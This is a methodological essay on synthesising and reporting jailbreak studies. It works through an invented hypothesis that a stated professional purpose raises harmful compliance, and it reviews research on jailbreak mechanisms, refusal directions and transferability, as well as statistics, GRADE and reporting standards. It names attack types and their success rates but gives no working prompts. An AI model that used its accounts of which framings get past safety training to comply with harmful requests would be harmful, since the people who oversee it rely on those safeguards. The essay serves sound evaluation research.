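(0.355 × 0.8) / (0.355 × 0.8 + 0.645 × 0.1) ≈ 82%.

If it doesn't appear, the belief falls to about 11%. The new test is powerful because the two explanations predict different results. Each set of three positive reports multiplies the odds of a common mechanism by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, while a positive result on the new test multiplies them by 8. Eight sets, or 24 positive reports, would multiply the odds by only about 7.5, even if the sets were independent.

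All four probabilities are guesses, so it helps to vary them. If separate causes would produce three positive contrasts only half the time, the belief rises to 44% instead of 36%. The update should be smaller if A and B suggested the hypothesis, since only C then tests it. To write the probabilities down, the author has to estimate how likely the results would be if the hypothesis were false. A list of supporting reports doesn't include that estimate.

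### Categories, predictors and mechanisms

Researchers who explain jailbreaks make three kinds of claim. The first is descriptive and sorts attacks into categories by a visible feature, such as a stated purpose. These categories help testers cover the range of attacks, but they don't explain why a prompt worked. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, classifies weaknesses by the domains of language that a model's training covered. It acknowledges that the specific reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood.

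*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) measured how far attacks rerouted a model's internal computation and found a correlation of 0.461 with success (p = 0.010). Three other measures, including the suppression of safety features, showed no significant correlation. This correlation of rerouting with success accounts for about 21% of the variation in success, and together with the p-value it implies about 30 cases. The paper concludes that successful attacks change the causal pathways from input to output. But writing a harmful answer may use different pathways from writing a refusal, in which case the rerouting would be a consequence of success rather than a cause.

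A causal mechanism is the process by which an attack produces compliance. To establish one, researchers have to manipulate the supposed cause, and even a successful manipulation can be misleading. The same drug can lower fever in patients with flu and patients with infected wounds, but that doesn't show that flu and wounds cause fever in the same way. A change inside a model that stops every jailbreak may likewise act on a later step that the attacks reach in different ways.

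### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the best-known unifying account of jailbreaks, tracing them to two failures of safety training. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and an attack can set these aims against each other. The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because a model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may understand kinds of request that it never learned to refuse.

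They used these ideas to design attacks, tested them on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 32 harmful requests, and labelled the responses by hand. They then tried the three best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude with 317 requests they hadn't seen while designing the attacks. The strongest attack succeeded on 93% of these with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. This shows the account is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence that the account is true, because a role-play prompt from a public website also succeeded on 86% with GPT-4.

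Their control experiments are more informative. One attack added rules about the wording of the answer, and a control version kept the form of the rules but reversed their content. On GPT-4, the attack succeeded on 8 of 32 requests and the control on none, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005 if the results count as separate samples). Since the two versions were similar in length, extra text alone can't explain the attack's success. In a second pair, the attack succeeded 7 times and the control twice, which is less conclusive (p = 0.15). Both experiments show that the content of an instruction matters, but not that it matters because two training objectives conflict inside the model. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, and describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

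The competing-objectives account can also fit opposite results. The role-play prompt succeeded on 24 of the 32 requests with GPT-4, 31 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and none with Claude. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request in that format. Their explanation is plausible, but if competing objectives explain every success and targeted training explains every failure, success rates alone can't refute the account.

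Both failures fit the invented hypothesis. The domain-based taxonomy treats a harmful request disguised as an educational one as an example of competing objectives, and a professional purpose seems similar. But a developer's safety training might have included few requests that mention work, in which case the failure would be mismatched generalisation. Someone could apply either label to the results of A, B and C without making a prediction that could prove wrong.

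Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training copies of an open model. If the problem is poor coverage, adding refusals of professionally framed harmful requests to the safety training should remove most of the framing effect, even on topics the new examples don't cover. If the problem is a conflict of objectives, some effect should remain, and it should grow when training rewards helpfulness more strongly. Later papers often rely on success rates instead. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to validate mismatched generalisation by showing that attacks that fail individually can succeed when combined. But the combined attacks might also succeed because their prompts are longer or more confusing.

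### One internal mechanism or several

Researchers can examine open models more closely because they can read the models' activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer while it processes text. In many studies, researchers treat a concept such as "harmful" as a direction in the space of these numbers. They compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

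Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, calculated the average change that each type of jailbreak made to the activations of four open models. They turned each type's change into a correction and tested it on jailbreaks of all types that had succeeded without it. No correction left more than 14% of them working, on average. A correction based on strings of meaningless characters also stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary English. Ball and colleagues concluded that the jailbreaks share a component, which may mean they work through a similar mechanism.

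Part of that success came from merely disturbing the model. A random change of the same size stopped 29% to 43% of the jailbreaks, sometimes by making the answers incoherent. The real corrections did much better, but a correction can work on attacks with different causes, so its success doesn't show that the attacks share one. Ball and colleagues also made all these comparisons within one model at a time, so the results don't show that different models share a mechanism.

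They then tested one possible explanation, that jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless to the model. Most successful jailbreaks did weaken the signal they took to represent harmfulness, but the jailbreaks that weakened it more weren't consistently more successful. On one model, a jailbreak that succeeded 97% of the time weakened the signal only slightly. They call their perspective correlational and ask for further work on cause and effect.

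*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict which prompts would succeed. On attack methods seen in training, the probes' accuracy was at least 70% in all five models and above 80% in three. On a method left out of training, average accuracy was usually below 70% and often worse than guessing. Only the probes for Mistral, which had no safety fine-tuning, did consistently better. Kirch and colleagues inferred that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

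The probes may also have failed on new methods because they had learned to recognise the methods they were trained on. If one method succeeds on 40% of requests and another on 4%, a probe can predict success fairly well by recognising the method, without detecting why it works. That wouldn't help it predict success for an unfamiliar method, even if all the methods shared a mechanism. Some methods also supplied few successes to learn from. The median success rate on Gemma was 4%, or about 12 of 300 requests. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't detect.

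The two sets of results are compatible if attacks take different routes to the same late step, which determines whether the model refuses or accepts a request. A correction at that step would work against many attacks, while a probe trained to recognise some of the routes would miss attacks that use others. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of this explanation.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three open models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's request, and refusal mainly at the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. To check this, they asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Strengthening the harmfulness signal began to change the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal signal generally left it at "No".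 The two signals therefore have different effects, even though either can lead to a refusal.

Ball and colleagues measured harmfulness mainly at the end of the input, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, models mostly represent refusal. Successful jailbreaks may resemble harmless requests there simply because the model is about to accept both. In a second analysis, Ball and colleagues averaged over all positions and found similar but mostly weaker patterns, so this explanation may not account for their whole result.

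Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal. The table shows how often it detected harmful requests that the model had complied with.

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasion | Prompt templates | Accepted without a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 54.6% |

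In the two Llama models, persuasion often led the model to represent the request as harmless, while the other attacks produced compliance even though the harmfulness signal usually remained. Persuasion is also the closest of these attacks to stating a professional purpose. In Qwen2, the harmfulness signal was detected least often with templates. The detector may be weak in that model, since it did no better on harmful requests that Qwen2 accepted without any jailbreak. Still, the results are evidence against all attacks working the same way, and they give some reason to doubt that one type of attack works the same way in every model.

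*HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. If the finding is correct, the models share a structure that attacks could exploit, but this would not show which attacks actually exploit it.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct challenge to inferring a shared cause from a shared effect. They calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with crime or pointing out that a question is incomplete. Strengthening any of these directions made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in nearly the same proportions. The directions differed mainly in the style of the refusals they produced. Similar behaviour after an intervention is therefore poor evidence of a shared internal cause. Joad and colleagues say they use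 such interventions to test whether a direction is relevant, and don't claim that refusals normally depend on it.

They describe their refusal directions as substantially dissimilar, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, while Ball and colleagues found mostly the same range between jailbreak types and called it considerable similarity. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Two directions at that angle are far from identical, but much closer than two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A protocol should state in advance what level of similarity would count as a shared mechanism. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a wider angle of about 75 degrees between two kinds of refusal in one model, and warns that treating refusal as a single thing would hide this difference.

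Other recent evidence favours a common mechanism. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied a model that accepts images as well as text. A defence based on jailbreaks from one dataset worked on other datasets, with success rates within 1.7 points of those for the original version. It also carried over between five categories of harm. But the researchers calculated the directions for those categories by comparing jailbroken responses with refusals, so the directions may reflect the difference between accepting and refusing, whatever caused it.

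Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue against looking for a single explanation. For each successful jailbreak, their method searches for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse again. It needed six changes on average, while earlier methods often failed after 20. These results show which changes are enough to restore a refusal in a particular case, but not that the jailbreak worked by making the opposite changes. Because the method searches each case separately, it could also find different changes for jailbreaks that have a common cause.

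### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

A jailbreak written for one model often works on another, which suggests that the models share something, but that might be as general as an ability to follow complicated instructions. Some researchers treat this transfer as evidence of a common cause. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), for example, takes it as a sign that models have weaknesses in common.

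In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested a more specific explanation. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each resulting prompt from each of 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 ordinary prompts. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer.

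So far, similarity had only been shown to predict transfer. The models came from three families, and models from one developer may share safety training as well as representations, so the training could have caused both the similarity and the transfer. To test whether similarity itself affected transfer, Angell and colleagues took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose in every pair, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model became more likely to work on the other.

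This is closer to a controlled test of a cause shared between models than most jailbreak research. But imitation changes a model's style and abilities as well as its representations, and transfer didn't rise and level off in step with similarity. A useful check would be to train a model in a way that changes it just as much without making it more similar to the target. When Angell and colleagues trained models to imitate others from the same family, similarity barely changed, so measuring transfer for those pairs would provide such a check.

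Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and don't work only because safety training fails to generalise. Their results don't fully separate these two explanations. Models with similar representations might also fail to generalise in similar places, so the same attacks would work on both. They also found that weaker graders greatly overestimate transfer, because they count any response that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak. Two models that give the same kind of useless answer would then seem to share a vulnerability.

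### The missing experiment

None of this work tests whether a professional purpose raises compliance, or whether it does so for the same reason in every model. A controlled experiment on the invented hypothesis would start with a list of harmful requests, each written in four versions.

| Version | Added text | Purpose in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Shows how often the model complies anyway |
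| Professional purpose | A sentence stating that the user needs the answer for work | Tests the framing |
| Length control | An irrelevant sentence of the same length | Removes the effect of a longer prompt |
| Private purpose | A sentence of the same length giving a personal reason | Shows whether any reason works as well |

The main result would be the difference between the professional-purpose and length-control versions. Because the request itself stays the same, its mildness and topic can't explain this difference. Every model should receive every version of every request, in random order, with the same number of attempts. This would make it possible to compare the effect of framing between models, which isn't possible with A, B and C.

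One grader should score all the responses by written criteria, without knowing which version produced each one. A second person should check a random sample from each version, because the grader's error rates may still differ between versions. Before the first test, the researchers should register the models, the analysis, and the predicted direction and minimum size of the effect. They should also commit to publishing whatever they find. These steps address selective reporting, at least for this experiment.

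The necessary number of requests depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

scenarios. For 20% against 45%, the rates in invented report B, this gives

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2475) / 0.0625 ≈ 51.1,

so about 52 independent scenarios per condition. B had 20. Thirteen requests in four wordings each would not count as 52. Using the same requests in both conditions can reduce the number. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.5, about 27 would do, but the researchers won't know the correlation in advance and should plan for 52.

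Comparing the effects in two models takes more data. Each effect is a difference between two rates, so the difference between two effects contains the sampling error of four rates. If the rates are similar in both models, this doubles the variance. Detecting a 25-point difference between the effects then takes about 103 scenarios for each version on each model, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 640.

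With 103 requests, four versions and five models, the experiment would produce 2,060 responses. At two minutes per response, a person could grade them in about 69 hours. This is realistic for a small team, and the experiment would provide better evidence about framing than any reanalysis of the four reports.

The registration should state how close two models' effects must be to count as similar, and the researchers should claim similarity only if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies within that margin. Finding no significant difference would not show that the effects are equal, because with 103 scenarios per cell and no gain from pairing, the interval extends about 17 points either way.

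### Results that would refute a common cause

The claim about all models would be false if the professional purpose lowered compliance in any one model, or if its effect in that model were precisely measured as close to zero. The drop that *CyberDualEval* found in Opus 5.5 would count against the claim only if the protocol treats teaching as a professional purpose. A common cause might still operate in the models where the purpose did raise compliance.

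To test that possibility, the researchers could break the framing into parts and test each one separately: a job title, a reason for asking, technical vocabulary and a claim to have permission. If only the job title mattered in one model and only the vocabulary in another, the same habit could not explain both effects. If the same element mattered in every model, the case for a shared habit would be much stronger. If three models had separate causes, and each cause was equally likely to involve any of the four elements, the chance that all three involved the same one would be (1/4)², or about 6%. In practice the chance is higher, because some elements are more obvious reasons for trust than others. Such a test could still justify odds like the 0.8 against 0.1 in the earlier calculation.

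A further check is whether the same requests changed in each model. Suppose the framing turned 26 of 103 refusals into compliance in each of two models. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, about 26 × 26 / 103, or 6 to 7 requests, would appear in both. A much larger overlap would fit a common cause, but it could also occur because borderline requests change easily in any model, whatever sentence is added. To support a common cause, the overlap should therefore be larger for the professional purpose than for the private one.

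The researchers also have to state in the registration which explanations they will accept for a model that doesn't show the effect. Otherwise no result could count against the hypothesis. Someone who believes in a common cause could argue that such a model has the same underlying weakness, but that its developer trained it against this particular framing, as Anthropic apparently did with role play in Claude v1.3. If the researchers want to allow this defence, they should name in advance the evidence that would support it, such as the model refusing harmless requests that mention work.

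Even if every model responded to the same element on the same requests, the experiment would show only that they share a pattern of behaviour and what triggers it. Joad and colleagues showed that different internal directions can produce almost the same rates of refusal, so the models could produce that pattern through different internal steps. To find out whether the models share a step, researchers would need to identify it in one model, use it to predict how framing changes another model's activations, and check whether reversing that change restores the refusal when equally strong changes elsewhere don't. This requires the models' weights, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

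## Stating the conclusion and its limitations

Anyone who combines the invented reports A, B and C today has to write a conclusion without results from the controlled experiment. Many readers will see only the title and abstract, so the choice of verbs there matters more than a careful paragraph near the end.

### Verbs for each kind of claim

| Claim | Wording that the invented reports support | Wording that needs more evidence |
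|---|---|---|
| Existence | Compliance with framed requests "was observed in" Model 1 | Framing "breaks" safeguards; models "are vulnerable" |
| Frequency | Model 1 complied with 40 of 50 framed requests, "according to" a keyword rule | Model 1 "complies with" 80% of such requests |
| Association | The success rate "was higher in" the framed condition | Framing "raised" or "increased" the rate |
| Cause | The results "are consistent with" an effect of framing, and also with milder framed requests | Framing "causes" compliance; it "exploits" a shared weakness |

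Even the existence claim depends on someone reading the transcripts. B's testers kept no transcripts, so the author can write only that the testers reported that Model 2 complied.

"Is consistent with" is the easiest of these phrases to misuse. Three positive contrasts are consistent with a common mechanism, but also with other explanations, such as lenient grading. The phrase is misleading unless the same sentence includes at least one of these alternatives.

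Writers can also overclaim through nouns and tenses. The phrases "the effect of framing" and "the professional-purpose vulnerability" both presuppose a cause. Writing "models comply" instead of "the three models complied" extends the claim to every model, including those nobody has tested.

A small p-value doesn't justify stronger wording in the conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which concerns variation between samples, from validity, which concerns systematic error. A's contrast is highly significant, so chance alone probably didn't produce it, but a lenient grader or a milder set of requests could have.

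Vicuna had the highest overall success rate under all three graders, but Nguyen and colleagues rightly say that their tables don't establish why, since the models differ in design, training and generation settings. A claim about how often jailbreaks succeed must also state what it averages. Under the keyword rule in their study, the mean success rate was 68.3% across the eight attacks, but 62.1% with the unmodified requests included.

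### Whether to ban causal words

Medical researchers have argued for years about causal language in observational studies, where researchers don't assign the treatment. *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, long told authors to reserve words such as "effect" for randomised trials and to describe other results as associations. Editors can easily enforce the rule, and it protects readers who would take "reduces" to mean that someone tested the treatment in a trial.

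Exaggeration seems to spread from press releases to news stories. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases from British universities. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories about it did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The study was observational, and its title appropriately uses the word "association".

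Hernán (2018), in *The C-Word*, argues against the ban on causal language. Researchers who want to know whether a treatment works have a causal aim, even if they call their result an association. Hiding that aim makes the study harder to judge, because readers can't tell which other differences between the groups the analysis needed to adjust for. Hernán wants researchers to state the causal aim and then discuss how far their data let them achieve it. Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes (2020) make a similar case for psychology in *The Taboo Against Explicit Causal Inference in Nonexperimental Psychology*.

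There is some evidence that the ban doesn't work as intended. For *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (2022), Haber and colleagues had reviewers rate the language of 1,170 articles from 18 journals. The most common linking word in the abstracts was "associate", and more than half of the reviewers thought that "association" had at least some causal meaning. In 44.5% of the articles, the recommendations implied a stronger causal claim than the sentences reporting the results did.

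*JAMA* has since reconsidered, and in 2024 it published a proposal by Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, the journal's editor-in-chief, to allow causal interpretations of some observational studies. Authors would have to state the causal question and the assumptions needed to answer it.

Hernán's approach suits jailbreak syntheses better than a ban on causal language. The invented hypothesis is causal, and an author who writes "is associated with" and then advises developers to retrain their models is still making a causal claim but hiding its assumptions. For reports A, B and C, those assumptions would be that the framed and plain requests were equally harmful and that each grader made the same errors in both conditions. Nobody has checked either assumption, so the author should ask the causal question and say that these reports don't answer it.

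Jailbreak testers also have less excuse for not running a controlled experiment than epidemiologists, who often can't run the trial they would like. A tester can delete one sentence from a prompt and send it again. If compliance fell in such an experiment, A's testers could write that the sentence raised compliance on those requests in Model 1.

### Limitations that change a sentence

Suppose the invented synthesis is titled "Professional framing defeats safety training" and ends with this paragraph: "This study has limitations, including small samples and differences between graders. Correlation does not imply causation." The paragraph is true, but a reader can't tell from it whether the 60-point contrast in A should be 55 points or zero, and the title still makes the causal claim.

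An informative limitation names the missing control, the likely direction of the error, its possible size and the sentence it weakens. For A's grader it might read:

A's testers did not check their keyword rule against human labels. The rule probably passes useless answers more often in the framed condition, which would exaggerate the contrast. If it recognised 95% of real successes in both conditions, but also passed 70% of framed failures and 15% of plain ones, the true contrast would be about 34 points instead of 60. Compliance would still be higher with framing.

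When the size of an error is unknown, the author can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. For example, A's framed requests may have been milder than its plain ones. Suppose every plain request was harmful, but some of the 50 framed requests were harmless and the model answered all of those. If 20 were harmless, the model would have complied with 20 of the 30 harmful ones, or 67%, and the contrast would fall to 47 percentage points. For the contrast to vanish, about 38 of the 50 would have to be harmless. Fewer would be enough if the keyword rule was also lenient, so the author should also show the combined effect of both errors. Anyone could count the harmless requests by reading A's public transcripts.

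Fiedler proposes a similar disclosure for automated graders: reporting Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) for each model, with an interval, and the difference in J between models. In his biology test, the difference for one grader was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. An interval that excludes zero is a warning against correcting both models with the same error rates. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, this shared correction did worse than no correction.

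Fiedler also states that his intervals cover uncertainty only about the questions he used, and that applying the results to other questions requires assuming that his are representative. A synthesis of jailbreak reports likewise needs to state that applying its results to other scenarios depends on the same assumption about the scenarios it includes.

### A real limitations section

Nguyen and colleagues, whose graders disagreed widely about translated requests, acknowledge that they tested three small open models on 50 requests and can't establish a general ranking of attacks. They didn't repeat the complete experiment, so they don't know how much the rates vary between runs, and they don't claim statistical significance. They also didn't validate the rubric grader in their setting.

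The lack of repeat runs matters even for their largest gaps. After the change in attempt budgets, DeepInception succeeded on 33 of 50 requests and the rewriting attack on 8. An ordinary test that treats these as separate samples gives a p-value below 0.00001, but it accounts only for chance in a single set of results. Each step of the rewriting attack depends on the one before, so a new run could try quite different prompts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 100 responses per request in their repeated-sampling test don't solve this problem, because they all come from one experiment.

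The paper discloses that Qwen3-30B both graded the final responses and helped construct two of the attacks, persuasive rewording and PAIR, which refines its prompts over several rounds. It says this may have affected the evaluation but doesn't suggest in which direction. The overlap probably raised the measured success rates of those two attacks, which would weaken the finding that persuasive rewording had the highest rate under this grader. The bias can't have been overwhelming in every case, since the same grader judged PAIR successful in only 31 of 150 cases.

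They are less consistent about the mechanism. When they sent unmodified requests 100 times each, the model eventually gave answers that the graders counted as harmful. In the abstract, they describe this as "suggesting probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion", meaning that safety training makes harmful answers rarer without ruling them out. In the conclusion, they more cautiously call suppression "a hypothesis for further study". They leave open whether the extra successes come from suppression or from sampling itself, which may produce incoherent text that the graders count as harmful.

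The word "suggesting" is cautious, but someone who reads only the abstract won't learn of the rival explanation. Adding "although incoherent outputs may account for some successes", for example, would have made the abstract consistent with the conclusion.

### Two abstracts for the invented synthesis

Both of these abstracts are invented and describe the same four reports. The first overclaims.

> **Professional framing defeats safety training in language models.** This meta-analysis of four studies, with 256 scenarios and four models, shows that stating a professional purpose makes models comply with harmful requests. This framing raised attack success from 18% to 69% (pooled odds ratio 8.5, p = 0.0002). The consistent effect reveals a common vulnerability. Developers should train models to disregard claims about a user's profession.

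The evidence supports the second.

> **Compliance with harmful requests that state a professional purpose: a structured review of four reports.** Three reports, each on a different model, compared harmful requests that stated a professional purpose (framed requests) with plain ones, allowing one attempt per request. The attack success rate was higher for framed requests in all three: 40 of 50 against 10 of 50, 9 of 20 against 4 of 20, and 3 of 8 against 0 of 8. A fourth report had no plain requests for comparison. No report varied framing alone, so the framed requests may have been milder, which could explain some or all of the differences. The reports also used different graders, and the keyword rule in the largest may have exaggerated its difference. The hypothesis came from the first two reports, so only the third and smallest can test it. We cannot predict the result for another model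 from three comparisons. The results are consistent with an effect of framing but do not establish one, nor do they show that different models comply for the same reason.

| Overclaiming version | Supported version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Defeats safety training" in the title | "Compliance with harmful requests" | None of the reports examined training |
| "Meta-analysis of four studies" | "Structured review of four reports" | Only three reports have a contrast, and their average would mix different graders and requests |
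| "Shows that … causes" | A causal question, then "was higher in" | The testers wrote the framed and plain requests separately |
| "From 18% to 69%" | Counts for each report | The 69% includes D's ten-attempt results, which have no plain counterpart |
| "p = 0.0002" | No pooled p-value | That figure treats the variation between reports as known, and the Hartung-Knapp method gives 0.055 |
| "Consistent effect" | Three separate contrasts | They range from 25 to 60 points, and two are compatible with zero |
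| "Reveals a common vulnerability" | "Or show that different models comply for the same reason" | The same counts could have several causes |
| No mention of where the hypothesis came from | "The first two reports suggested the hypothesis" | A and B can't independently confirm an idea drawn from them |
| "Developers should train models" | No recommendation | The advice would work only if framing is the cause, and could make models refuse legitimate professionals |

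The supported abstract is longer, mainly because it gives the counts and the reasons for doubt. If a journal's word limit requires cuts, the author should cut the description of the fourth report before cutting the sentence about framing alone.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

Medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain a body of evidence is. They rate the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for serious problems in any of five domains. GRADE wasn't designed for jailbreak studies, but its questions transfer reasonably well to them. The table applies those questions to the claim that adding a professional purpose raises compliance by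 at least 10 points.

| Domain | Question | Invented reports A, B and C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way testers ran the studies distort the results? | Separately written requests, an unvalidated keyword rule, dropped scenarios | Down two |
| Inconsistency | Do the results differ more than chance explains? | All positive, with overlapping intervals, but too few to reveal moderate differences | None |
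| Indirectness | Do the studies address the question asked? | Three models, for a claim about every model | Down one |
| Imprecision | Does the interval include values that would alter the conclusion? | The average of 44 points has an interval from −3 to +90 | Down one |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable results likely to be missing? | Nobody registered the tests, and three reports are too few to check | None, but suspected |

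A, B and C are closer to observational studies than to experiments because, although the testers chose the prompts, they didn't use the same requests in the framed and plain versions. The rating therefore starts at low and ends at very low. A reviewer who started at high would also end at very low, even after lowering the rating by only one level for bias. The separately written requests could also count as indirectness, but counting one flaw in two domains would exaggerate it.

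Under GRADE, reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence when an effect is large, typically when one rate is more than twice the other. The framed rate was 4 times the plain rate in A and 2.25 times in B, and C's plain rate was zero. However, reviewers normally don't raise the rating when the risk of bias is serious, because biases such as the errors of A's keyword rule can also produce large effects.

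The ratings also have standard wording. Santesso and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, suggest saying that a treatment "probably" has an effect when certainty is moderate, that it "may" have one when certainty is low, and that "the evidence is very uncertain" when certainty is very low. The synthesis could therefore state that the evidence is very uncertain about the effect of a stated professional purpose on compliance, which doesn't claim that there is an effect.

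A rating of "very low" applies only to the claim being rated. It doesn't weaken the claim that Model 1 complied with some framed harmful requests, which a few confirmed transcripts would establish. The rating alone also doesn't show why it was given. Authors should publish the whole table because the reasons matter: more scenarios would fix imprecision but not bias.

### What reporting standards ask for

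McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* to improve how AI developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, initially for chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow the standard state what a test measures, why that matters for the threat, how the testers built and graded it, which model they used and how they elicited its capabilities. They also report the results with their uncertainty, compare them with human performance, and explain how the results informed their conclusions. A jailbreak report that met these requirements would supply many of the entries in the extraction sheet.

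The US government's counterpart is still a draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the initial public draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for qualified claims that stay within a benchmark's scope. NIST's companion report, AI 800-3, recommends statistical models related to the hierarchical model described earlier. Using results for 22 language models on three benchmarks, it argues that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

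These documents apply only partly to jailbreak tests. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft as focusing on what models can do, whereas a jailbreak test measures whether safeguards hold. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate domain. Guidance from NAAIMES (July 2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red teaming, even when it is automated, and also leaves out the interpretation of results.

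STREAM and NIST AI 800-2 are written for people reporting their own evaluations. Neither sets rules for combining other people's results, such as how to search for reports, choose among several rates in one paper, detect shared scenarios, reconcile graders or decide whether to pool. PRISMA and SWiM cover searching and summarising but don't mention attempt budgets or automated graders, so an author has to draw on all four.

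### Releasing results without spreading harmful text

Authors can release nearly all the data that a synthesis needs without publishing anything dangerous. A table of request IDs, topics, conditions, attempt numbers and each grader's verdicts contains no instructions, but readers can use it to recalculate rates at different attempt budgets, pair the conditions and correct for clustering.

Re-grading requires the original responses, and some may contain working malicious code or advice on weapons. Nguyen and colleagues ask researchers to keep the information an audit would need while handling sensitive outputs appropriately, and to protect labellers from unnecessary exposure. Authors could share sensitive responses with named researchers under a written agreement that allows their use only for re-grading. For the most dangerous material, an outside reviewer could grade the responses on the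 authors' own computers and publish only the verdicts. "Available on request" is a weak promise unless the paper also states who decides, by what criteria and how quickly.

### Checklist for authors and reviewers

| Subject | Authors provide | Reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The contrast, minimum effect and eligibility rules, in a dated protocol | Whether the protocol came before the results, and which reports suggested the hypothesis |
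| Search | Sources, dates, search terms and near misses | Whether the terms favour successful attacks |
| Counts | Successes and distinct scenarios for every condition | Whether percentages match the counts |
| Attempts | Responses allowed, responses scored and stopping rule | Whether the baseline had the same budget |
| Models | Version, system prompt and sampling settings | Whether two names refer to one model |
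| Scenarios | Sources and topics, with any exclusions | Whether reports share requests, and whether the requests are really harmful |
| Graders | Success criteria and error rates for each condition | Whether a person labelled a random sample without knowing the condition |
| Uncertainty | Intervals suited to small samples, with repeated responses grouped by scenario | Whether the highest cell was one of many |
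| Synthesis | Reasons for pooling or not, and results without each report | Whether another reasonable method alters the conclusion |
| Prediction | A prediction interval, or a statement that the reports can't predict the next model | Whether the abstract claims more |
| Cause | The causal question, its assumptions and the main rivals | Whether any report varied the supposed cause alone |
| Limitations | Missing control, direction, size and affected sentence for each | Whether the title and abstract reflect them |
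| Certainty | A rating with the reason for each change | Whether one flaw counts twice |
| Public data | Verdicts for every attempt, the extraction sheet and code | Whether the published rates can be recalculated |
| Harmful transcripts | Restricted access for re-grading, with named terms and a contact | Whether an independent person has read a sample |
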